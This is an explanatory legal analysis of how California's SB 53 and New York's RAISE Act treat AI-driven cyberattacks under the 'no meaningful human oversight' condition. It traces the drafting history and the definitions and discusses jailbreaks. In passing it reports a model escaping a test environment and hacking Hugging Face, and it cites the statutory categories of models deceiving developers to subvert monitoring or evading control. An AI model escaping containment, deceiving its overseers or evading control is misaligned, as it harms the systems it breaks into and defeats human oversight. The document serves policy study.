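# The "no meaningful human oversight" condition on cyberattacks in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

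## What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, and what depends on "catastrophic risk"

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is its close counterpart. Both require the companies that train such models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", which the statutes define at length, and to report the most serious incidents to the state. Neither sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

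Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This human oversight condition largely determines whether a developer must assess, disclose or report the danger that its model will do great damage by hacking.

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the new bill, called it "much narrower" and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

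Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. She had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations on developers but was not specific enough, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. She signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely tracks California's law, though *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, notes a few important differences. Illinois has also enacted a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

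### Whom the laws bind and who enforces them

Both laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. CalMatters (2025) gave Google and OpenAI as examples of companies the California law affects. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

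New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but it exempts academic research at accredited colleges there. A large developer must file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts before it develops or runs a frontier model in New York. It must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, according to the New York State Senate's online copy of the section, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026).

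In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports through a portal it already runs, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation depending on severity; an earlier version of the bill allowed up to $10 million. In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services receives the reports and may write rules. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) rules out private lawsuits under the act.

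These penalty clauses cover only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but neither clause sets a penalty if they fail to do so.

### The definition of catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above a high threshold. That work includes developing, storing, using and deploying the model, so a model that never leaves the company can create the risk too. Harm crosses it if more than 50 people die or are badly hurt, or if property losses and damage exceed $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

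- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (the weapons item);
- engages, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it (the conduct item);
- evades the control of its developer or user (the evasion item).

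The definition covers intangible property, so the loss need not be physical, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. The words "single incident" matter for cybercrime, where large totals often build up from many small thefts. A hundred separate intrusions that cost $20 million each would total $2 billion without any one of them reaching the threshold. Neither law defines when a string of intrusions by the same group becomes one incident.

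The definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes three kinds of risk, even if they meet all its other conditions: risk from information that anyone could get in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, risk from lawful activity of the federal government, and risk of harm from a model combined with other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

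The human oversight condition applies only to the conduct item, so the weapons item can still cover a case in which a person directs a model step by step towards a nerve agent. If a person directs a model through a cyberattack in the same way, the conduct item may not apply, depending on what "meaningful" oversight is and whose oversight counts. The statutes define neither "meaningful human oversight" nor "cyberattack".

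The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), which gives section 1420 as revised on 3 April 2026, has the same conduct item as California's section 22757.11, word for word. The enacted wording is a safer guide than summaries of these laws, which sometimes contain errors. For example, the National Law Review's summary assigns the duty to set up an internal whistleblowing channel to all frontier developers, but SB 53 imposes it only on large ones.

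California's law differs from New York's in the text around the definition. SB 53's opening findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the catastrophic risks that could come from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". The corresponding finding in New York's amending bill mentions catastrophic risks without listing any. Findings create no duties of their own, but these are the best evidence in the California text that its drafters had misuse by people in mind as well as accidents. SB 53 also instructs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, and New York's act has no such clause.

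### The duties that use the term

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out its protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the developer then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risk from its own internal use of the model, including the risk that the model circumvents oversight. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards. California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) call for a description "in detail" of how it "handles" them. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

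Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in the system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model. Giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or test it does not count as deployment, so it does not require a report.

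A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, by default every three months. In California the developer may set another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, but in New York the office must agree to it. Both states exempt these summaries from public-records requests.

Both laws also forbid a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer must also not mislead anyone about its compliance with its own framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

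Of the two laws, only California's SB 53 includes whistleblower protections. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

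SB 53's whistleblower chapter has its own copy of the definition of catastrophic risk, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). This copy refers to a "foundation model", a general-purpose model of any size, instead of a frontier model, so a frontier developer's employee can raise concerns about a model below the computing threshold. The human oversight condition is the same in both copies. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, put the penalty for violating the whistleblower protections at $10,000, compared with $1 million for other breaches of the act.

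Incident reports are the duty on which an actual cyberattack would test the definition. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of these:

1. unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make the model work) that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
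3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has, under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Either state may accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule instead. The public will see only anonymised annual summaries, from 2027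 in California and 2028 in New York.

Cyberattacks fall under the reporting duty mainly through the second kind of incident. The first and third kinds both require a death or an injury, and the first concerns an attack on the model's own weights. The second, read naturally, requires harm on the scale in the definition, so it excludes an attack that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion, whether or not a person was in charge. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the summer 2026 OpenAI hack, in which one of the company's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and that Wiener called this a mistake. OpenAI has since asked for an amendment requiring monitoring for such conduct during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen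 its AI safety laws*.

### What changes when an attack lies outside the definition

Suppose a criminal group uses a frontier model to disable a hospital chain's computers. Members of the group pick the target and approve each stage. Patients die, and losses exceed $1 billion. If the group's involvement counts as meaningful human oversight, the attack falls outside the conduct item. It then also falls outside the whole definition of catastrophic risk, unless the model evaded the control of its developer or user.

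The developer then has no duty under either law to set a capability threshold for that use, plan safeguards against it or summarise tests for it in a transparency report. It also does not have to report the attack, despite the deaths. A misleading statement about how useful the model is to such a group would not be a statement about catastrophic risk. An employee who warned the attorney general could not rely on the danger ground in the whistleblower chapter, though California's general whistleblower law would still apply to reports of legal violations.

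Many developers will want to cover such attacks in their frameworks anyway, but the laws do not make clear what legal effect that would have. A large developer is liable if it fails to follow its own framework. Because both laws define a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, a company could argue that a chapter on hacking by human criminals is not legally part of the framework. The attorney general could answer that the company published one document and promised to follow it. That answer better fits the laws' emphasis on public commitments.

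Attackers remain subject to the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and state computer-crime laws, whether or not they use an AI model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave duties and remedies under other law in place. Developers also remain free to publish threat reports, in which some of them describe misuse by criminals or foreign governments they found among their users. SB 53 encourages developers to disclose more than the minimum in their transparency reports.

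Even if an attack met the definition, the state would gain more information than power to intervene. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear authority to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law. When an attack does not meet the definition, the practical loss is that officials may learn of it late, or only from what the company chooses to disclose.

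New York has more room to close that gap without new legislation. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets the state's office consider further reporting or publication requirements where these would serve safety and transparency. The office's annual report may also recommend changes to any part of the act. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power to add reporting duties. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend updates, but it does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

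## How cyberattacks came under the human oversight condition

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have covered the hospital attack described above whether or not a human was directing it. That draft listed cyberattacks separately from other crimes among the dangerous things a model might do, and only the entry for other crimes had a condition about human oversight. In early September 2025, less than four weeks before Newsom signed the bill, its drafters merged the two entries, and the condition has applied to both cyberattacks and other crimes since.

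### SB 1047 and the July draft of SB 53

The vetoed SB 1047 used the term "critical harm" for what SB 53 calls catastrophic risk. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The model could either conduct the attack itself or provide "precise instructions" for it, so the bill covered such an attack even if a person broke into a power company by hand while following a model's directions.

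SB 1047 covered other crimes in a separate entry with the same damage threshold. That entry applied to a model that acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. A cyberattack on a retailer, which is not critical infrastructure, could count only under this entry or a final one for other harms of comparable severity. SB 1047 therefore put some cyberattacks under a human oversight condition, though a weaker one than the condition in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

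SB 1047 used different words for a model that acts without being asked. Developers had to report certain safety incidents, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". If "limited" oversight had meant the same thing, the drafters could have repeated that phrase. They probably meant it to cover a wider class of cases, including those in which a user asks for something criminal and then leaves the model to do it. The bill is also the earliest of these bills to use the three nouns "oversight, intervention, or supervision".

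SB 53 began in January 2025 as a much smaller bill. When the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed it that April, it provided for planning a public computing cluster and protecting employees who reported "critical risks". Amendments on 8 July added the duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents. The amended text defined catastrophic risk through a list of four "dangerous capabilities", which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out for its hearing on 16 July. One was the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Another was the capacity to commit extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony "with limited human intervention".

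The cyberattack entry was broader than SB 1047's. It no longer required an attack on critical infrastructure, and "assist" is easier to meet than "precise instructions", since almost any useful answer to a hacker's question could count as assistance. But the harm had to exceed 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and the developer's work with the model had to materially contribute to it.

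At the July hearing, Wiener agreed to a long set of committee amendments. They lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 and named murder and assault among the crimes. They did not change the phrases "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" and "limited human intervention."

### The merger in September 2025

The conduct item took its present form in the text of 5 September 2025. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, also lists amendments on 2 September, so the merger may have happened a few days earlier. The wording did not change again before enactment, as the three items that the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) listed after the signing match those in the 5 September text.

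If a ransomware gang broke into companies itself and used a model only to debug its tools, the July text would have treated this as assistance and counted it if the harm was large enough. The September text probably does not count it, because the model must itself be "engaging in" the cyberattack. If the model instead did the breaking in and a gang member approved each stage, the July text would also have covered this, because the model was conducting a cyberattack. The September text covers it only if the approvals are not meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision.

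The merger also narrowed the entry for other crimes. "Limited" allows some human involvement, but "no meaningful" requires that any involvement amount to very little. The longer list of nouns narrows the entry too, because all three must be absent. Suppose a person watches a model run an extortion scheme and could stop it at any time but never does. The July text would have applied because human intervention is limited. The enacted text may not apply, because the person may still be exercising meaningful supervision.

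Other changes in the same amendments follow the same pattern. The July text referred to a model's "capacity" to do dangerous things, while the September text refers to an incident in which the model does them. Harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" no longer counts unless it comes from a single incident. The July text required developers to describe how they tested for risks "resulting from malfunctions, misuse, and foundation models evading the control" of people. The September list of topics that a developer's framework must cover does not include the word "misuse".

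### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 had acquired its main duties. The New York bill had no separate entry for cyberattacks. Critical harm had to come about either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model that acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Hacking could count only under the second route. Harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm and the developer could have foreseen and reasonably prevented it.

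The words "no meaningful" appeared in New York's bill about three months before they appeared in California's. The California wording looks like it combines SB 1047's three nouns with New York's adjective. The Assembly's analyses of SB 53 do not credit New York for the phrase, and the resemblance could be a coincidence. But the committee was comparing the two bills by July, so California's drafters had access to New York's text.

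The amendment that Hochul signed in March 2026 then replaced New York's definition with California's. The act now names cyberattacks, so an attack no longer has to match a crime in New York's penal law. But an attack now falls outside the definition if it had meaningful human oversight or supervision, whereas previously only meaningful intervention excluded it.

| Text | What counted as a cyberattack | Condition on cyberattacks | Condition on other crimes |
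|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, passed August 2024, vetoed | Attack on critical infrastructure that the model conducts or gives "precise instructions" for | None | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack" | None | "limited human intervention" |
| SB 53, committee amendments, July 2025 | Unchanged | None | Unchanged |
| SB 53, 5 September 2025, and as enacted | Cyberattack that the model itself engages in | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Same as for cyberattacks |
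| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | No separate entry; hacking counted only as a crime | "no meaningful human intervention" | Same as for cyberattacks |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Same as enacted SB 53 | Same as enacted SB 53 | Same as enacted SB 53 |

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles these laws in its general design, but its cyberattack clause may not have the same condition, because similar bills differ on this point. New Jersey's A 5275, for example, lists weapons, autonomous crime and evasion of control but not cyberattacks. How Illinois treats a human-directed cyberattack campaign depends on the wording of SB 315, not on California's drafting history.

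### The recorded reasons

In its analysis for the hearing on 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen ways in which the drafters had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". One was "narrowing and refining various definitions", and the committee's example was the folding of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". The committee repeated this entry in its analysis for the Assembly floor. Neither list mentions the removal of "assist" or the new oversight condition on cyberattacks.

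According to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, Wiener also described the changes there, including lighter duties for smaller developers, the attorney general's loss of rule-making power, annual reviews of safety frameworks and the $1 million penalty. These changes affect who must do what, and they were probably the ones that most concerned the people at the hearing.

The best evidence of the reason for this change is a July letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups, which the committee reprinted at length. The groups complained that the list of dangerous capabilities included things existing software could already do, citing the ability to "assist in a cyberattack" and to commit a crime with "limited human intervention". Both phrases were gone by September. Other changes in the September text also matched the groups' objections. The new text merged the separate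 terms for dangerous capabilities and catastrophic risk, cut the words "scheme" and "course of conduct", and excluded public information and cases in which the model did not materially contribute.

That is a close match, so the change was most likely a concession to industry. The trade groups had suggested leaving out blackmail, theft by deception and "cyber threats" altogether, but all three remain in some form. In the part of their September letter that the committee printed, the groups thanked Wiener for improvements and did not raise the cyberattack wording again.

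The groups' argument was about marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Governor Newsom's working group had recommended that legislators focus on it. On this view, an attack that a model carries out by itself is a new danger, while help for a human hacker may not be. This would give the merger a coherent purpose. But the drafters could have answered the objection more easily by applying the weapons item's phrase, "expert-level assistance", to cyberattacks. This would have excluded trivial help and kept attacks in which a model supplies skills that the attackers lack. Nobody recorded why the drafters chose an oversight condition instead.

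But some of the committee's own writing suggests that its staff thought the bill still covered attacks by people using a model's help. Its September analysis still warned that "malicious entities, including state sponsored actors" could use models for large attacks on power grids and other targets. It also justified the whole list of risks by noting that a model can write malware, which once took a skilled computer scientist. Both are dangers of assisted attacks, and if the staff had thought the bill no longer covered these, they might have been expected to say so.

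The passages are weak evidence, though, because the staff carried them over almost unchanged from July, when the bill still covered assistance. They added the new conduct item to the list, but in the same discussion they left phrases that the amendments had removed, such as "damage to rights in money or property" and "large developer". The same caution applies to SB 53's finding about "malicious uses" and "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking", because it was already in the July draft, when it fitted the definition better than it does now. The finding still has more weight than the committee's analysis, because the legislature enacted it.

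Supporters of the bill did not raise the change in the letters that the committee printed. In July the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, listed AI-enabled hacking among the risks SB 53 was meant to address. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill in September, described catastrophic risks only by the size of the harm. Neither letter discusses whether a person might be directing the model.

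### How a court might use the deleted words

California courts start with a statute's words and turn to its drafting history when those words have more than one reasonable meaning. "Meaningful" oversight clearly has more than one, so a court deciding a dispute over the conduct item would probably look at the drafts.

A well-established rule favours the developer here. In *Rich v. State Board of Optometry* (1965), a California appeal court treated the legislature's rejection of a provision in an earlier version of a bill as very persuasive evidence that the final act does not include it. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), when it declined to read into asylum law a stricter test that one chamber's bill had contained and the final act lacked. The rationale is that judges should not restore words that legislators considered and removed.

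But courts recognise that legislatures drop words from bills for many reasons. In *Mead Corp. v. Tilley* (1989), a pension case, the Supreme Court refused to treat the unexplained removal of one word from an earlier bill as decisive. The federal decisions do not bind California courts on the meaning of a California statute, but lawyers on both sides would cite them. The attorney general would argue that SB 53 resembles *Mead*, because the only recorded reason for the change is a general remark about definitions, and that the act tells courts to construe it liberally.

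The outcome should depend on which deletion is at issue. The developer has a much stronger argument about the deletion of "assist". The word was deleted after trade groups specifically objected to it, and the weapons item still covers assistance, which shows that the drafters knew how to include it. The attorney general could reply that the definition still depends on whether the developer's work "will materially contribute" to the harm, and that assistance is a form of contribution. But the same sentence also requires the model to engage in the cyberattack, so a court is unlikely to hold that a model falls under the conduct item merely because it answered an attacker's questions.

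Human-directed campaigns in which the model does the hacking are harder cases. In July these came under "conduct" rather than "assist", so the removal of "assist" does not settle them. The change from "limited" to "no meaningful" is more relevant, because it weighs against reading the condition as met simply because people played a small part in the attack, which is what "limited" would have meant. A gang member who makes two or three important decisions may have limited but meaningful involvement.

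None of the drafts specifies whose involvement counts, and the question does not come up in the recorded objections. The legislative history contains no statement that the drafters wanted to exempt every attack with a criminal in charge, and the trade groups' complaint about existing software is a different argument. The inference that legislators deliberately excluded assisted attacks is reasonably strong for attacks in which a model merely helps, but much weaker for attacks that a model carries out under a criminal's direction.

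A New York court would have less guidance. New York's June 2025 text never covered assistance in a cyberattack as such, so its legislators had no such word to delete. They adopted California's definition after it was final, and no California court had interpreted it by then. A developer could still ask a New York judge to consider the California drafts as background to the borrowed wording. The judge would have to decide how far the negotiations over California's bill are evidence of what New York's legislators meant.

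## Which acts by a model the definition covers

Each of the three items in the definition of catastrophic risk describes something the model does, and the wording determines how much of an attack the model itself must carry out.

### Helping an attacker and carrying out an attack

In the weapons item, a person makes or releases the nerve agent and the model supplies expertise. In the conduct item, the model itself must be "engaging in" the cyberattack or crime. Courts usually presume that different words in neighbouring clauses have different meanings, so a model that only explains a software flaw to a hacker probably falls outside the conduct item. The removal of "assist" in September 2025 supports this reading. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* makes the same distinction, summarising the items as "enabling weapons creation, committing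 serious crimes, or escaping developer control".

California's main computer crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, can be used to argue either way about whether the definition covers a model that writes a working break-in tool for a hacker. Under the text in Justia's *CA Penal Code § 502* (2024), a person who "provides or assists in providing a means of accessing" a computer in violation of the section commits an offence, with the same penalties as for simple unauthorised access. The attorney general could argue that such a model has therefore done something California already treats as hacking. The developer could answer that section 502 lists this offence separately from accessing, damaging and disrupting computers, so the legislature mentions help when it wants to cover help. The developer's argument is a little stronger, because supplying a tool is not, in ordinary English, carrying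 out an attack.

For the listed crimes, the attorney general could also argue that a model's help to a human criminal is enough. Under the conduct item, the test is whether the conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". In both states a person who intentionally helps an extortionist can be guilty of extortion, so a model that writes the ransom demands might meet that test. This argument does not extend to cyberattacks, because the model's conduct must itself be the attack. Accepting it would also have an odd result, since help with ransomware could count as extortion while equivalent help with a purely destructive attack would not count.

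Neither argument would help the state much. A hacker who asks a model for help decides what to do with it, so the human oversight condition would usually exclude the case, unless an attacker's own involvement does not count as oversight.

It is harder to say where assistance ends and conduct begins. A language model only produces output, and other software turns that output into actions such as running a command or sending a file. If the conduct item required the model to act directly, it would never cover a language model. Both laws define an AI model as a system whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments", which suggests that acting through software is enough. The exclusion for harm from a model "in combination with other software" also suggests this, because it applies only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

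A model that issues commands to a program that executes them is engaging in the attack. A model that writes malicious code for a person to inspect and launch is probably assisting. An intermediate case is a person who pastes each of the model's commands into a terminal without reading it. The model chooses every step, and the person only enters the commands. A court could reasonably call this the model's conduct, although the developer would point out that a human performed every act that touched the victim's computer.

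### How the human oversight condition fits into the sentence

The human oversight condition in the conduct item applies to both cyberattacks and the listed crimes. The condition, which begins "with no", describes the noun "conduct" and comes before the word "either", which introduces the choice between a cyberattack and one of those crimes.

The drafters could have limited the condition to crimes by writing "a cyberattack or, with no meaningful human oversight, conduct that would constitute" a crime. They came close to this in July 2025, when cyberattacks had their own entry. California's whistleblower chapter repeats the definition (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*), shortening the later words to "if committed by a human" but keeping the condition in the same place.

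Most published summaries attach the condition to cyberattacks as well as crimes, including Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* shortens the start of the item to "Autonomous cyberattack". That label can mislead, because a model can plan and execute an entire intrusion by itself while a person watches and is ready to stop it. Such an attack is autonomous in the everyday sense, but it may not meet the condition.

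The condition is met only if meaningful oversight, meaningful intervention and meaningful supervision are all absent, because "no" before a list joined by "or" rules out every item on the list. A hotel with no pool, gym, or restaurant, for example, lacks all three.

| Meaningful oversight? | Meaningful intervention? | Meaningful supervision? | Is the condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Yes |
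| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

An act with two of the three kinds of human involvement also falls outside the definition. The attorney general would probably need to show that all three were missing, so a developer could defend itself by showing that any one was present.

"Meaningful" and "human" should apply to all three nouns, because adjectives before a parallel list normally modify every item in it. If "meaningful" applied only to "oversight", any intervention would defeat the condition, even someone restarting a crashed program halfway through the attack. The drafters probably didn't want a demanding test for oversight and almost none for intervention.

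### What counts as a "cyberattack"

Neither law defines "cyberattack". The word is not among the twelve terms defined for SB 53's main chapter in AGORA's copy of the act, the six defined in California's whistleblower chapter, or the sixteen defined in the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act. A court would start with the word's ordinary meaning and might then look at how other statutes treat similar acts.

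Section 502 of California's Penal Code covers nearly everything that people call hacking, though it does not use the word "cyberattack." It prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without permission, copying, altering or destroying its data, disrupting its services and introducing a virus. To "access" a computer includes to "communicate with" its resources, which could literally cover scanning, in which an attacker sends messages to many computers to find out which have weaknesses. But the person must also lack permission, and the owner of a public website arguably permits anyone to contact it.

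New York's computer offences, in Article 156 of the state's Penal Law, are narrower in places. Unauthorised use of a computer is a misdemeanour. It becomes a felony if the intruder means to commit another felony or knowingly gains access to certain protected material, such as medical records. Altering or destroying data is "computer tampering", whose most serious form starts at $50,000 of damage. Copying data is a separate offence, with conditions on the data's value, its content or the copier's purpose. No offence specifically covers flooding a service with traffic until it fails, though a prosecutor could try to treat this as unauthorised use.

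The federal law on securing government information systems defines "incident" more broadly than either. In Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), the term covers anything that, without lawful authority, "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system. It also covers violations of security policies, so an employee who breaks an acceptable-use rule can cause an incident without attacking anyone.

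California has defined "cyberattack", but only for schools. *Cal. Ed. Code § 35265* defines it as damage to or alteration of a system or data through unauthorised access, or the unauthorised denial of access to legitimate users. This closely matches what section 502 calls an "injury", so the definition covers computer crimes that do damage but not those in which the intruder only looks at or copies data.

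| Act | California Penal Code section 502 | New York Article 156 | Federal "incident" | California Education Code "cyberattack" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in without changing anything | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Breaking in and copying data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unless the intruder also alters or damages something |
| Disrupting a service | Yes | Probably, as unauthorised use or as tampering if data are altered | Yes | Yes |
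| Scanning alone | Arguable | Arguable, if the person knows that the owner has not given permission | Only if it imminently endangers a system or breaks a law or policy | No |

The office that will receive SB 53 reports already works with two of these definitions. Its cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, collects reports of cyberattacks on schools. Cal-CSIC's *Report to California Legislature Regarding Cybersecurity Reporting Required by AB-2355* (2024) describes "incident" as a broader category than "cyberattack". In the year to October 2023, the centre counted 14 cyberattacks, all involving ransomware or other malicious software, and 17 data breaches, 13 of which did not involve ransomware. It noted that some data breaches do not include cyberattacks.

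A developer who wanted to exclude data theft from SB 53 would cite this definition because it is California's own definition of the same word. The developer could also argue that the legislature narrowed it deliberately. As introduced, the school bill (LegiScan's *CA AB2355*) covered any "attempt to damage, disrupt, or gain unauthorized access", and the enacted version dropped attempts and mere access. But the definition applies only to the article on school reporting, and the published copy marks it as effective only until 1 January 2027. It was written to decide which events a school district must report, which has little to do with the dangers of AI models.

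Ordinary usage is the better guide. Most people would call breaking into a company's network and stealing its data a cyberattack, but they would not use the word for scanning alone. Scanning also cannot do $1 billion of damage by itself, so whether it counts as an attack will rarely determine whether a risk is catastrophic.

Whether an attack begins with the scan or the break-in could affect the human oversight condition. Suppose a person reviews a model's scan results, picks a hospital from the list and then leaves the model to break in unaided. The person was involved in the attack if it began with the scan, but if it began with the break-in, their part was over before the attack started, and the developer would have a harder time showing that anyone oversaw the conduct. Neither law defines the starting point, but the reference to a "single incident" favours treating the scan and the break-in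 as one event, at least when one closely follows the other.

Even if data theft counts as a cyberattack, the harm must still be "damage to, or loss of, property" above $1 billion. Although a company still has its designs after a model copies them, it is natural to treat the lost value of a trade secret as damage because the definition covers intangible property. New York's offence of unlawful duplication already takes this approach, since it can apply when copying deprives the owner of more than $2,500 in economic value.

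The state would have a weak case if a badly configured model accidentally crashed a service by sending it too many requests. "Attack" suggests hostility or at least purpose, and the offences in section 502 require a person to act "knowingly". But the conduct item compares the model with a human wrongdoer only for the listed crimes, so for cyberattacks the state may not need to prove what the model knew. It could rely on what the model did, such as guessing passwords or disabling a firewall.

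New York could settle some of this by regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Department of Financial Services' rulemaking authority as broad and notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. In a Cybersecurity Law Report article, Vivek Mohan, a partner at Gibson Dunn, expected strict enforcement of clear duties such as filing a disclosure statement, but found it unclear how the department would enforce vaguer standards, including what makes an incident reportable. A rule defining "cyberattack" would reduce that uncertainty in New York, though it would not bind a California court.

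### Whether theft and extortion add anything

Many of the costliest cyberattacks are also theft or extortion. A ransomware gang, for example, locks a company's files and demands payment to unlock them, which is both extortion and a cyberattack under every definition above. Listing theft and extortion separately does not bring more of these attacks under the definition, because the human oversight condition applies to the listed crimes as well as to cyberattacks. The attorney general therefore cannot avoid the condition by calling an attack extortion.

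The crimes matter more if a court reads "cyberattack" narrowly. Some gangs copy a company's data and threaten to publish it, leaving the company's systems untouched. That is not a cyberattack under the Education Code's definition, but a model that did it without meaningful human oversight would still be engaging in extortion. Using stolen passwords to take money from bank accounts would also count as theft, even if a court found that the intrusion itself caused no damage.

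Both laws also cover schemes that involve no hacking. A model that impersonated a chief executive and persuaded the finance department to transfer money might never enter a computer without permission. This would be theft by false pretense, which both laws name. If a court gives "cyberattack" its ordinary meaning, the separate references to theft and extortion would, in the digital world, mainly add schemes of this kind.

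### Evading control, and whether a jailbreak is enough

The evasion item covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It does not mention cyberattacks, but an attack can fall under it if the harm is large enough and arises from an incident in which the model evades control. The item has no human oversight condition, so a person's involvement would not automatically exclude the attack.

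How much this helps the state depends largely on whether a model has evaded its developer's control when a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass the developer's safeguards, succeeds. A criminal may need a jailbreak to get hacking help from a commercial model. If a successful jailbreak counts as evasion, the definition would cover many human-directed campaigns that fall outside the conduct item.

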